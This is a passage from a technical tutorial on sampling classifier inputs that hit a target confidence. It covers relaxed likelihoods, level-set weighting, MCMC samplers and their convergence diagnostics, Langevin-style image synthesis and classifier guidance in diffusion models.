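u \mid x \sim \mathcal N(f(x)_i,\, \sigma^2), \qquad u^* = 1,
$$

where $u^*$ is the value that the noisy number should take. The other classes need no terms of their own. Since all the probabilities add up to one, a confidence near 1 in class $i$ forces the rest towards zero.

An input that is ambiguous between classes $i$ and $j$ needs two numbers:

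$$
u_1 \mid x \sim \mathcal N\big(|f(x)_i - f(x)_j|,\, \sigma_1^2\big), \qquad u_1^* = 0,
$$

$$
u_2 \mid x \sim \mathcal N\big(\min(f(x)_i, f(x)_j) - \max_{k\neq i,j} f(x)_k,\, \sigma_2^2\big), \qquad u_2^* = 0.5 .
$$

The first number meets its target when the two chosen classes have equal confidence. Used alone, it would also count an obvious 3 as ambiguous between 1 and 7, because the classifier gives both of those digits a confidence near zero. The second number prevents this. It is the confidence of the weaker chosen class minus that of the strongest other class, and it reaches 0.5 only when the two chosen classes share all the probability equally.

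For an input that is equally ambiguous between all classes, one number is again enough:

$$
u \mid x \sim \mathcal N\big(\max_i f(x)_i - \min_j f(x)_j,\, \sigma^2\big), \qquad u^* = 0 .
$$

The gap between the largest and smallest probabilities is zero only if they are all equal.

The reduced score for an ambiguous target peaks at the same prediction as the full score but penalizes near misses differently. For example, a picture might get a confidence of 0.48 for each of the two chosen digits. If the remaining 0.04 all goes to one other digit, the reduced score at $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = 0.05$ is 0.49 of its maximum, while the full score is 0.62. If the eight other digits share the 0.04 equally, the two scores are 0.88 and 0.82. The reduced score also penalizes a gap between the two chosen classes more strongly. When probability moves from one to the other, their difference changes twice as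 fast as either confidence, so a width of 0.05 on the difference amounts to 0.025 on each. The same $\sigma$ therefore does not always mean the same tolerance across target types, which matters when comparing their results.

These reductions do not make a rare prediction more common. If the generator produces almost no pictures that look equally like all ten digits, a one-number target will not change that. Unusual targets, such as probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes, still need the full score or a reduced form designed for them.

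### Which inputs remain as σ shrinks

Booth and colleagues state that the relaxed posterior approaches the true posterior as $\sigma$ goes to zero, but this does not define the true posterior. *When do explicit penalties improve flow matching?* (2026) notes that a hard constraint restricts the admissible samples but does not generally determine how probability is distributed among them. The relaxation does determine that distribution.

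Let $t$ be the target confidence and $x_k$ a point where $f(x_k) = t$. Very close to that point, $f(x) \approx t + f'(x_k)(x - x_k)$. For a small $\sigma$, only this neighbourhood matters, and its total weight is

$$
\int p(x)\, e^{-(f(x)-t)^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx \;\approx\; p(x_k)\int e^{-f'(x_k)^2 (x-x_k)^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx \;=\; \sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\;\frac{p(x_k)}{|f'(x_k)|} .
$$

The factor $\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma$ is the same for every point on the level set, so rescaling removes it and leaves the prior divided by the steepness of the prediction.

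With more input dimensions, the limit is a distribution over the level set with density proportional to $p(x)/\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$. *Sampling From A Manifold* (Diaconis, Holmes and Shahshahani, 2012) derives the same density from conditional probability theory. If the target fixes several probabilities, $\sqrt{\det(JJ^\top)}$ replaces the gradient norm. The rows of $J$ are the gradients of the individual probabilities, with one class left out because its probability follows from the others. Graham and Storkey give the version for generators, in which the prior is $p(z)$ and the gradients are with respect to the latent vector. A Dirichlet score leads to the same limit as $\alpha$ grows.

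Suppose that inputs in the two-class example also come in two equally common styles, thin and thick. For thin inputs the classifier is $f$ as before, but for thick ones its confidence is $1/(1+\exp(-8x))$, which rises twice as steeply. Both styles have a prediction of 0.5 at $x = 0$, and the prior is the same there. Yet two thirds of the samples will be thin, because the range of $x$ with a prediction near 0.5 is twice as wide for thin inputs and so contains more of the prior.

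This is also what we would get by drawing many inputs from the prior and keeping those with a prediction within 0.001 of the target. We could instead keep the inputs with $x$ within 0.001 of the level set, whatever their prediction. Then half would be thin and half thick. As the tolerance shrinks, both procedures converge to the same level set, but they weight it differently. This ambiguity, called the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, arises whenever one conditions on a set of zero volume.

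The choice can matter a good deal. *The Right Measure for Physics-Constrained Generation* (2026) studied generators that must satisfy physical equations, treating the limit of small noise as the physically correct answer. In its controlled tests, leaving out the gradient factor raised the error in the posterior to 20 times the level of sampling noise. The bias grew as the constraint's sensitivity varied more from place to place. Such errors can be hard to see. When Diaconis and colleagues plotted correctly and incorrectly weighted points on a doughnut-shaped surface, the two plots looked much alike, although standard statistical tests detected the difference.

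A classifier has no physical noise to determine the weighting, so the right choice depends on the question. The gradient factor should stay if users want to know which ambiguous inputs the classifier is likely to meet. But if they want to survey the whole boundary between two classes, the factor is a problem because it makes samples sparse wherever the classifier switches abruptly. Multiplying the relaxed likelihood by the size of the gradient cancels the factor in the limit. *Bayesian Constraint Relaxation* (2018) uses this correction to sample evenly from a doughnut-shaped surface. The correction requires gradients, so it would not work with the CLEVR renderer.

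The limit does not depend on how we measure closeness to the target. For example, using log-odds, $\log(f/(1-f))$, instead of probabilities multiplies the gradient by a factor that depends only on $f$. Since $f$ is constant on the level set, this factor cancels. *Coulomb gases under constraint* (2019) gives the general argument. The choice still matters at $\sigma = 0.05$, because a miss of 0.05 in log-odds is much smaller than a miss of 0.05 in probability.

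The limit also assumes that the level set exists and that the gradient on it is not zero. A target of exactly 1 fails the first condition in the two-class example, since $f(x)$ approaches 1 but never reaches it. This hardly matters with $\sigma = 0.05$, because the score is high for $x$ above roughly 0.7. That range includes most of class B, so the samples look like ordinary members of the class. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, $x$ would have to exceed about 2.3 for a high score, which is beyond the class average. Targets of this kind need some tolerance to keep the samples typical, so reducing $\sigma$ as far as possible would be a mistake.

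### Asking for a class is not asking for a confidence

The earlier activation methods used a class target, $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. In the two-class example, with B as the chosen class, this product is exactly half the density of N(2, 1), so the samples are ordinary members of class B in their usual proportions. About 7% of them have a confidence in B below 0.9, and 2.3% lie below $x = 0$, where the classifier would choose A. Only 1.1% have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6, the same share as under the prior.

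For a class that is well represented in the prior, a class target and a confidence target of 1 give similar samples. They come apart when the user removes the class from the prior to look for confident mistakes. Suppose the prior in the example contains only class A, N(−2, 1), and we again ask for B. The class target gives a density proportional to

$$
\frac{\exp(-x^2/2)}{\exp(2x)+\exp(-2x)},
$$

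which is symmetric around zero. Half of the samples are inputs that the classifier correctly assigns to A, and the most common sample is an even split. The low probability of B is not enough to exclude these inputs, because the prior contains so many more of them than of confident mistakes.

With a Gaussian confidence target of 1 and $\sigma = 0.05$, the likelihood at an even split is only $\exp(-50)$ of its maximum, far too small for the greater frequency of such inputs to offset. The posterior instead peaks near $x = 0.78$, where the classifier is about 96% confident in B even though every input belongs to A.

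## Drawing samples with Markov chains

The prior and the relaxed likelihood determine the posterior, but we still need a way to draw latent vectors from it. Both MIT studies used Markov chain Monte Carlo, though a much simpler method would work for some targets.

### Drawing from the generator and keeping what matches

The simplest sampler is rejection sampling, which draws pictures from the generator and keeps those with a prediction near the target. To sample the relaxed posterior exactly, it keeps each picture with a probability equal to its relaxed likelihood divided by the maximum relaxed likelihood. In the two-class example, with a target of 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.05$, it keeps about one draw in 150.

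If one input in a thousand matches, a million draws give about a thousand matches. Maryam and colleagues measured 0.27 ms per picture for a VAE, so generating a million pictures takes four and a half minutes, plus the time to run the classifier. The matches are independent, and the method has almost nothing to tune. The same million pictures can be reused for every other target, such as all 45 pairs of digits.

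Direct draws also show how common the target prediction is. If a million draws contain no match, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three pictures in a million qualify. MCMC doesn't provide this estimate because it never computes the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule. If a random walk fails to reach the target, we don't know whether any pictures qualify.

Booth and colleagues compared Bayes-TrEx with searching the test set, not with this baseline. For 12 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the classifier gave two digits a confidence of 40% to 60% each. At that rate, a million generated digits would include about 1,200 such images. The comparison therefore shows that a generator is useful, but not how much the Markov chain adds. In their January 2020 study, they did plot 3,000 direct draws of houses and rockets beside their posterior samples, and many more of the posterior samples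 were ambiguous. But each posterior sample was the end of a whole chain, so it took many more runs of the classifier than a direct draw.

Drawing samples directly becomes impractical when the target is very rare or the generator is slow. Each CLEVR scene takes 3.75 seconds to generate, so if one scene in a thousand matches, finding each match takes about an hour. A million draws would take 43 days.

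### Metropolis-Hastings

A random walk can do better because it stays near good inputs once it has found them. The standard version is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (Mukherjee and Vats, 2026) traces to a 1950s physics application. Applied to latent vectors, it works as follows.

1. Start at some latent vector $z$, for example a random draw from the prior.
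2. Propose a new vector $z^*$, usually by adding Gaussian noise to $z$.
3. Generate the picture for $z^*$, run the classifier, and compute the acceptance ratio

$$
r = \frac{p(z^*)\,L(z^*)}{p(z)\,L(z)} \cdot \frac{q(z \mid z^*)}{q(z^* \mid z)},
$$

where $L$ is the relaxed likelihood and $q(z^* \mid z)$ is the probability density of proposing $z^*$ from $z$.

4. If $r$ is at least 1, move to $z^*$. Otherwise, move with probability $r$. If the walk stays put, record $z$ again as the next sample.
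5. Repeat many times and discard the early samples, called the burn-in or warmup, because they still depend on the starting point.

Gaussian noise makes proposing $z^*$ from $z$ as likely as proposing $z$ from $z^*$, so the second fraction in $r$ equals 1.

Suppose the walk in the two-class example is at $x = 0.10$ and proposes $x = 0.05$. The target is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.05.

| | $x = 0.10$ | $x = 0.05$ |
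|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in B | 0.599 | 0.550 |
| Relaxed likelihood, as a share of its maximum | 0.143 | 0.609 |
| Prior density | 0.0548 | 0.0542 |
| Likelihood times prior | 0.0078 | 0.0330 |

The ratio is 0.0330/0.0078, or about 4.2, so the walk always makes this move. The reverse move, from 0.05 to 0.10, has a ratio of about 0.24, so the walk makes it about a quarter of the time.

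These probabilities make the method correct. The posterior is 4.2 times as high at 0.05 as at 0.10, so in the long run the walk is near 0.05 about 4.2 times as often. It accepts a proposed move from 0.05 to 0.10 only 1/4.2 of the time and always accepts the reverse, so it makes the two moves equally often. This holds for every pair of points, so once the walk's distribution matches the posterior, it stays the same.

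The user still has to choose the size of the proposals. In this example the posterior is roughly a bell curve of width 0.05. With proposals of typical size 0.01, the walk accepts about 94% but moves very little each time. With proposals of size 1, it accepts about 6%, so it usually stays where it is.

### Many short chains

In their January 2020 study, Booth and colleagues implemented this algorithm in Gen, a language for describing probability models and sampling from them. They started many chains in parallel, each at a separate draw from the prior, and used a Gaussian proposal centred on the current vector. They ran each chain for longer than they thought the burn-in lasted, kept only its last state, and resampled from these final states with replacement.

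The acceptance ratio contains no gradient, so the procedure works with any renderer and with remote classifiers that return only probabilities.

Keeping one state per chain gives independent samples, since the chains never interact. It also takes a lot of computation, because every chain needs its own burn-in. Margossian and Gelman (2023) describe the same trade-off in general in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?* They explain that a thousand chains with one draw each give a thousand independent samples, but averaging over more chains does not remove the error from a burn-in that was too short.

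The resampling step is harder to justify. If every chain has the same weight, resampling only duplicates some samples and drops others. With the GAN as the prior, fewer than ten distinct latent vectors remained after resampling, which the study attributes to an overconfident classifier. Equal weights would have kept most of a large set of chains, so either there were few chains or, more likely, the resampling gave more weight to the few that had come near the target. In the second case, most of the chains had probably not converged.

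### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A random walk must take short steps to stay in the thin layer around the level set, but the layer can be long. Suppose the layer is 0.05 thick, the steps are about 0.05 long, and the walk has to travel a distance of 2, or 40 step lengths. Because a random walk keeps doubling back, this takes about $40^2 = 1{,}600$ steps, while a walk that kept going in one direction would need only 40.

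Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gets much of this saving by giving the walk momentum. Mukherjee and Vats compare it to a ball rolling in a frictionless bowl, where the height of the bowl at each point is minus the logarithm of the probability. For a target confidence $t$ in one class, and with a standard normal prior, the height is

$$
U(z) = \tfrac12 \lVert z\rVert^2 + \frac{(f(g(z)) - t)^2}{2\sigma^2}.
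$$

The second term makes a steep-sided channel along the level set. The ball can roll far along this channel while the sides keep it from leaving.

Each HMC step starts by giving the ball a random push $r$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The computer then follows the ball's path with a series of "leapfrog" updates, each of which changes the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step, and the momentum by another half:

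$$
r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(z), \qquad z \leftarrow z + \epsilon r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(z).
$$

The end of the path is the proposal. If the path were computed exactly, the total energy $H = U(z) + \tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$ would stay constant and the walk would accept every proposal. Because the updates are approximate, the walk accepts the proposal with probability $\min(1, \exp(H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}))$. The proposal can thus be far from the starting point and still have a good chance of acceptance.

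HMC uses $\nabla U$, which requires differentiating the prediction through both the classifier and the generator. The size of $\nabla U$ varies widely. In the two-class example, the slope of $U$ is about 38 at $x = 0.10$ but only 0.27 at $x = 2$, where the classifier assigns almost all probability to one class and small changes to the input hardly affect the prediction. The gradient is therefore least helpful at the start of a chain, when HMC still has to find the level set.

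The user also has to choose the step size $\epsilon$ and the number of leapfrog updates. Too few updates bring back the random walk, and too many let the path curve back towards its starting point. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) introduced a sampler that chooses the number automatically. The sampler extends the path by 1 update, then 2, then 4 and so on, each time choosing at random whether to run forwards or backwards in time. It stops when the path starts to turn back on itself, then picks one of the points it has visited as the next sample. Only running forwards until the path turned back might not sample the right distribution, because the reverse path might stop somewhere else. The sampler also tunes $\epsilon$ during the warmup.

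For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Booth and colleagues used the No-U-Turn sampler from Pyro, a probabilistic programming language. The CLEVR renderer provides no gradient, so for CLEVR they used a random walk. It adds Gaussian noise to continuous values, such as an object's position. For discrete values, such as an object's colour, it draws a value that is most likely to be the current one. HMC also cannot directly handle discrete variables, so a differentiable renderer alone would not have let them use it.

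### What the runs cost and when they stopped

All the timings below come from a single NVIDIA GeForce 1080 graphics card. Each total is the number of samples times the seconds per step.

| Data | Sampler | Samples per run | Seconds per step | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Random walk | 500 | 3.75 | 31 min | 5.2 h |
| MNIST | No-U-Turn | 2,000 | 1.18 | 39 min | 6.6 h |
| Fashion-MNIST | No-U-Turn | 2,000 | 1.96 | 65 min | 10.9 h |

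Booth and colleagues averaged their reported confidences over ten runs. One CLEVR target, a scene with no cubes that the classifier labels as having five, needed 1,500 samples per run, which took 94 minutes.

More than a second per step is slow for such small networks, probably because each No-U-Turn step contains many leapfrog updates, each of which needs a new gradient. In the 39 minutes of one MNIST run, a VAE at the speed given earlier could make 8.7 million pictures. If one picture in about 4,400 matched, direct drawing would produce 2,000 matches in that time, ignoring the classifier's running time and differences in hardware. It would also cover all 45 digit pairs at once, while one No-U-Turn run per pair takes 29.5 hours. Direct drawing is therefore probably better for the more common targets on MNIST. The random walk is easier to justify on CLEVR, where every picture takes a lot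 of computation.

Booth and colleagues chose the stopping points heuristically, based on the sampler's apparent performance and the amount of computation required. They noted that the more rigorous methods they knew of required either a trusted reference sampler or special properties of the posterior. Choosing when to stop is still difficult. In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". However, standard checks catch many failures.

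### Chains that get stuck

The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. The most common measure of agreement is

$$
\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{B}{W}},
$$

where $N$ is the number of samples in each chain, $B$ is the variance of the chains' averages, and $W$ is the average variance within a chain. If all the chains are exploring the same distribution, their averages are close together and $\hat R$ is near 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains and an $\hat R$ below 1.01. They first split each chain in half, so that a chain that is still drifting disagrees with itself, and replace the values with their ranks, so that a few extreme values cannot hide a problem.

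The older $\hat R$ threshold of 1.1 is too lenient. Vehtari and colleagues explain that all the chains may first move towards the centre of the distribution, where they look similar, and spread out again only later. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives an example in which $\hat R$ fell below 1.1 within 100 iterations, so stopping at that threshold would have ended the run too early.

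In the previous section's example of thin and thick inputs, suppose that one latent entry controls the style, with thin inputs near −1 and thick ones near 1, each with a spread of 0.2. Suppose also that a chain almost never crosses between the two groups. Each chain then shows no obvious problem on its own. But if two chains are in each group, the formula above, applied to the eight half-chains, gives an $\hat R$ of about 5.4, and the rank-based version gives about 1.7, either of which is a clear warning that the chains have not mixed.

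But if all four chains start in the same style, $\hat R$ is close to 1 and the user never learns that the other style exists. With two equally common styles and starting points drawn from the prior, this happens one time in eight with four chains and one time in 512 with ten. Rarer regions are much easier to miss. If 1% of starting points lead to a region, 100 chains still have a 37% chance of missing it. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own analysis, where $\hat R$ was at most 1.006 but all four chains had started in the same region.

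In level-set sampling, we should compute $\hat R$ for each latent entry, or for visible features such as stroke width when several latent vectors can produce the same picture. Every chain that reaches the level set has a prediction close to the target, so an $\hat R$ computed from the classifier's confidence can be close to 1 even when the chains are in different regions. For the same reason, similar confidences across ten runs are not evidence of convergence.

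The simplest remedy is to restart from new points drawn from the prior. This finds more regions but does not give them the right weights. If no chain ever changes style, about half will end up with thin inputs and half with thick ones, but thin inputs make up two-thirds of the posterior. We can also choose the starting points from a large batch of direct draws, with probability proportional to their relaxed likelihood. The chains then start in roughly the right proportions, provided that the batch contains enough near matches.

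Annealing $\sigma$ helps chains cross the barrier. Suppose the target is an even split and two parts of the level set lie on either side of a region where the classifier is certain. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the relaxed likelihood in that region is $\exp(-50)$ of its maximum, and no chain will cross it in small steps. At $\sigma = 0.2$, it is about 0.04 of its maximum, so crossings are common. A chain can therefore spread out while $\sigma$ is large and settle as $\sigma$ shrinks. Only samples drawn at the final $\sigma$ should count. Annealing does not guarantee the right proportions either, since chains stop crossing at some point as $\sigma$ shrinks and keep the proportions they had then.

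### Correlated samples and large latent vectors

A chain can visit every region and still give little information, because each sample resembles the one before. The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average. If the correlation between neighbouring samples is $\rho$ and it fades geometrically with distance, then $N$ samples are worth

$$
N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.
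$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the 2,000 samples of an MNIST run are equivalent to 105 independent ones, and the 500 of a CLEVR run to 26. When correlation is strong, a plot of several chains shows them drifting slowly and separately, or staying flat for long stretches if the walk keeps rejecting proposals. $\hat R$ is then often also above 1.01, and in this case running the chains for longer does help.

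Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total effective sample size above 400, mainly so that the diagnostics are reliable. This threshold is still common. For example, *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) starts four chains from the prior, discards the first 20% of each, and accepts a run only if $\hat R$ is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400 for every parameter. A single CLEVR run of 500 samples could exceed 400 only if consecutive scenes had a correlation of about 0.11 or less, which is unrealistic for a walk that makes small changes to a scene. Ten pooled runs could exceed it with a correlation of up to 0.85.

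Some users need fewer samples. Margossian and Gelman show with a model of an influenza outbreak that 40 draws, equivalent to about 20 independent ones, led to the same practical conclusion as 4,000. A small sample is also enough for someone who wants to look at a dozen varied borderline digits. A claim such as "half of the false cubes are cylinders" requires more, because its standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 independent samples and 2.5 with 400.

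The ordinary $\hat R$ does not work when each chain contributes only one sample, as in the January 2020 procedure, because it needs variation within each chain for comparison. Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, solve this by starting a group of chains from each starting point and comparing the groups' averages. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the chains still depend on where they started and the burn-in was too short. With one sample per chain, even perfectly converged groups of $M$ chains give a nested $\hat R$ of about $\sqrt{1 + 1/M}$, so each group needs at least 50 chains for the expected value to fall below 1.01.

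Sampling is harder when the latent vector is large. Hoffman and Gelman cite estimates that the computation needed for an independent sample grows with the number of dimensions $D$ roughly as $D^2$ for a random walk and as $D^{5/4}$ for HMC. Going from 5 latent entries to 512 would multiply the computation by about 10,000 for a random walk and by about 330 for HMC. These rates assume well-tuned samplers and no isolated regions. When the latent vector is too large for the sampler, the chains typically stay close to their starting points, and $\hat R$ remains high however many chains we run. Restarting does not help, because every new chain is just as slow. The options are a generator with fewer latent entries or a sampler that makes better use of gradients, such as one based on Langevin steps or one that learns to propose good latent vectors.

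## Gradient guidance and learned samplers

Using the classifier's gradient to guide each step, or training a second network to output suitable latent vectors, makes it practical to sample larger images. Both approaches weaken the guarantee that a Markov chain gives.

### The three-term update

The Langevin algorithm adds a gradient to the random walk of Metropolis-Hastings. To sample from a distribution $p(x)$, it proposes

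$$
x' = x + \tfrac{s^2}{2}\nabla\log p(x) + N(0, s^2)
$$

and then accepts or rejects $x'$. This is the same as HMC with a single leapfrog update of size $s$, where the random push supplies the noise.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, applied this idea to images of a chosen class $c$, with the target distribution $p(x)\,p(y=c\mid x)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the gradient splits into two parts. Giving each part its own step size leads to

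$$
x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1\nabla\log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2\nabla\log p(y=c\mid x_t) + N(0,\epsilon_3^2).
$$

The prior term makes the image more plausible, the class term raises the classifier's confidence in $c$, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one image.

The class term uses the gradient of the log-probability because the gradient of the probability can vanish. In the two-class example, the confidence in B at $x=-2$ is 0.0003 and its slope is 0.0013, so a search that followed this slope would barely move. The slope of the log-probability at the same point is about 4.

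For the prior term, Nguyen and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes noise from its input. If $R(x)$ is its output for $x$ and the training noise had variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$
\nabla\log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x)-x}{\sigma^2}.
$$

For example, with a standard normal prior, the best denoiser shrinks $x$ to $x/(1+\sigma^2)$, so the formula gives $-x/(1+\sigma^2)$. This is close to the true gradient, $-x$, when $\sigma$ is small.

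The two-class example also shows what each term contributes. If the chosen class is B and both gradient terms have the same weight, their sum is proportional to $2-x$. With matching noise and small steps, the samples follow N(2, 1), the distribution of ordinary class B inputs. Without noise, every run ends at $x=2$, wherever it starts. Without noise or the prior term, the classifier gradient is always positive, so $x$ keeps growing far beyond any plausible input and becomes a one-dimensional version of a fooling image.

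Nguyen and colleagues explain earlier methods in the same way. The searches that produced fooling images used only the class term, which amounts to treating all images as equally plausible. Other methods also shrank the pixel values slightly at each step, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior. These methods still added no noise, so runs differed only in their starting point, and many ended at nearly the same image.

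### Why the samples do not follow the stated posterior

The update leaves out the accept-or-reject step because that step requires the value of $p(x)$, and the autoencoder provides only its gradient. The resulting error is small if the steps are small. In the example, with $\epsilon_1=\epsilon_2=0.1$ and a noise variance of 0.2, the samples have a variance of 1.05 instead of 1.

The separate step sizes matter more. For small steps, the update samples roughly from

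$$
p(x)^{2\epsilon_1/\epsilon_3^2}\; p(y=c\mid x)^{2\epsilon_2/\epsilon_3^2},
$$

which is the stated posterior only if $\epsilon_1=\epsilon_2=\epsilon_3^2/2$. Nguyen and colleagues got their best images with $\epsilon_1=10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2=1$ and $\epsilon_3=10^{-17}$. The exponent on the classifier would then be $2\times10^{34}$. The small-step formula does not really apply when $\epsilon_2=1$, but these settings clearly describe a climb towards high confidence and not a random draw. Ordinary computer arithmetic would even round such small noise away when adding it to a number near 1. They chose the settings because the images looked better and more varied, which is a reasonable aim for an image generator. It does mean that we cannot use the samples to estimate, say, how often the classifier's confident images of a volcano contain snow.

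### Results on ImageNet

The variants differ mainly in where they search and how they model the prior. Most search over the 4,096 activations in one layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. A generator turns these activations back into an image.

| Variant | Search space | Prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Denoiser for images | Blurry; little change over hundreds of steps |
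| Method of May 2016 | Features | No learned prior on features | Realistic, but often the same image |
| PPGN-h | Features | Denoiser for features | Faster change than PPGN-x; images no better than in May 2016 |
| Joint PPGN-h | Features | Generator and AlexNet as a joint denoiser | Much faster change and better images |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Features | Same, but trained without noise | Best images; slightly slower change |

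The noiseless variant produced 227 × 227-pixel images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues scored the uncropped 256 × 256 versions with Inception, a separate classifier that had not guided the search. Inception recognised the intended class in 59.6% of the samples, compared with 76.1% of real images. This is good evidence that most of the samples do more than fool AlexNet.

The samples were less varied than real images. The average structural similarity between two samples of the same class was 0.23, compared with 0.10 for real images. In 829 classes the samples were more varied than the least varied class of real images. An earlier generator, AC-GAN, did better on this measure, with 847 classes, but Inception classified only 10.1% of its 128 × 128 images correctly. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank their samples to that size, the figures were 770 classes and 54.8%.

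The same generator can be combined with other networks. For a hidden unit known to respond to faces, the search returned human faces, dog faces and houses with windows that resemble eyes, which a developer might not have thought to look for. But when Nguyen and colleagues used an image-captioning network to guide the search, they again found some unrecognisable images with high scores. A learned prior therefore makes fooling images less common but does not eliminate them.

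We can instead target a chosen confidence $t$ by replacing the class term with the gradient of the Gaussian relaxed log-likelihood, $-(f-t)\nabla f/\sigma^2$. The new term raises the confidence $f$ when it is below $t$ and lowers it when it is above.

### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

A diffusion model already contains a denoiser for every noise level. Let $x_t$ now be the partly denoised image at step $t$:

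$$
x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon .
$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. The network's estimate of the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, is approximately $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla\log p(x_t)$, so it also provides the prior's gradient.

Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, adds the classifier's gradient to this estimate at each step. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, write it as

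$$
\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - w\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla\log p(c\mid x_t).
$$

Because the sampler subtracts the estimated noise, the minus sign moves the image towards class $c$. With $w=1$, the formula follows Bayes' rule. A larger $w$ gives the classifier more influence.

To request a whole prediction $\mathbf p$ instead of a class, we can replace $-\log p(c\mid x_t)$ with the cross-entropy

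$$
H = -\sum_l p_l\log f_l(x_t), \qquad
\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + w\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla H .
$$

If $\mathbf p$ puts all the probability on $c$, this is the original formula. Otherwise, $H$ is smallest when the prediction equals $\mathbf p$. The slope of $H$ with respect to the classifier's raw score for class $l$ (before conversion to a probability) is $f_l-p_l$. For example, if the target is an even split between corgi and bread and the current prediction is 0.8 for corgi and 0.2 for bread, the slopes are 0.3 and −0.3, so guidance lowers the score for corgi and raises the score for bread.

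Guidance with cross-entropy corresponds to the relaxed likelihood $\prod_l f_l^{\,wp_l}$, so the weight $w$ sets the tolerance. In the two-class example with a target of 0.5, $w=1$ gives a posterior of exactly N(0, 1), and only 8% of the draws have a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising $w$ to about 100 increases this to 95%, which matches the Gaussian score with $\sigma=0.05$. Weights that work well for class labels may therefore be much too small for an even split.

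### Noisy images and even splits

The formula requires a classifier that works on noisy images, but the one under study was usually trained only on clean ones. Training a version on noisy images does not solve the problem when the target prediction is an even split. If a noisy image is equally likely to become an obvious corgi or an obvious loaf, a good classifier for noisy images predicts (0.5, 0.5). This already matches the target, so guidance makes no change, and the finished image is still obviously one or the other.

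The correct guidance term is the gradient of

$$
\log \mathbb E\big[L(x_0)\mid x_t\big],
$$

where $L$ is the relaxed likelihood and the average covers all the clean images that $x_t$ could become. For a class label, this average is simply the noisy classifier's probability, so the problem does not arise. In the corgi and bread example, it is nearly zero because none of the possible finished images is ambiguous.

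One approximation is to estimate the clean image,

$$
\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},
$$

and run the original classifier on it. But $\hat x_0$ is an average of the possible clean images. In the early steps it can be a blur of corgi and loaf that itself gets an even split. Guidance is more reliable in the later steps, when $\hat x_0$ is sharp, though by then the content of the image is largely settled. We therefore still have to check the prediction for the finished image.

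### Why strong class guidance avoids the boundary

With a class label as the target, a large $w$ makes ambiguous samples rarer. For class B in the two-class example, the distribution is proportional to N(2, 1) times $f(x)^{w-1}$. At $w=10$, this last factor is 1/512 for an input with $f(x)=0.5$ and almost 1 for an input with $f(x)$ very close to 1. The share of exact samples with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6 falls from 1.1% at $w=1$ to about 0.004% at $w=10$.

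The slope of $\log f$ is 2 at the boundary and about 0.001 at $x=2$, so guidance pushes samples strongly where the classifier is unsure and barely moves them once it is certain.

Zhao and Schwing observed this in trained diffusion models. Their simplest data had one class near −1 and the other near 1. When they increased $w$ and kept the starting noise the same, the paths bent further away from the boundary at zero. When they replaced the classifier with a linear one, the paths changed completely, and at $w=1$ a noticeable share ended in the wrong class. Guidance therefore depends heavily on the classifier's gradients at noisy points, which can be poor even if its predictions on clean images are good.

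Even at $w=1$, the guided model and a model trained with class labels behaved differently when started from the same noise. Zhao and Schwing question the assumption, used to derive guidance, that the noise added at each step does not depend on the class. That assumption holds in the standard process, so imperfect networks and the finite number of steps seem more likely causes of the difference.

The evidence on boundaries comes mostly from data with one or two dimensions. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Schwing tested classifier-free guidance, which compares the noise estimates with and without a class label. Raising its weight from 1.25 to 2.75 worsened the FID from 6.15 to 46.37. Because this method uses no separate classifier, it cannot probe a given one. But most modern image generators use it, so their usual output is probably a poor source of borderline images.

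Zhao and Schwing reduced the 46.37 to 22.69 by training another network to move samples towards similar real images. When the target prediction is an even split between classes, this correction could be harmful because the nearest real image is often one that the classifier labels with high confidence.

### Training a network to draw latent vectors

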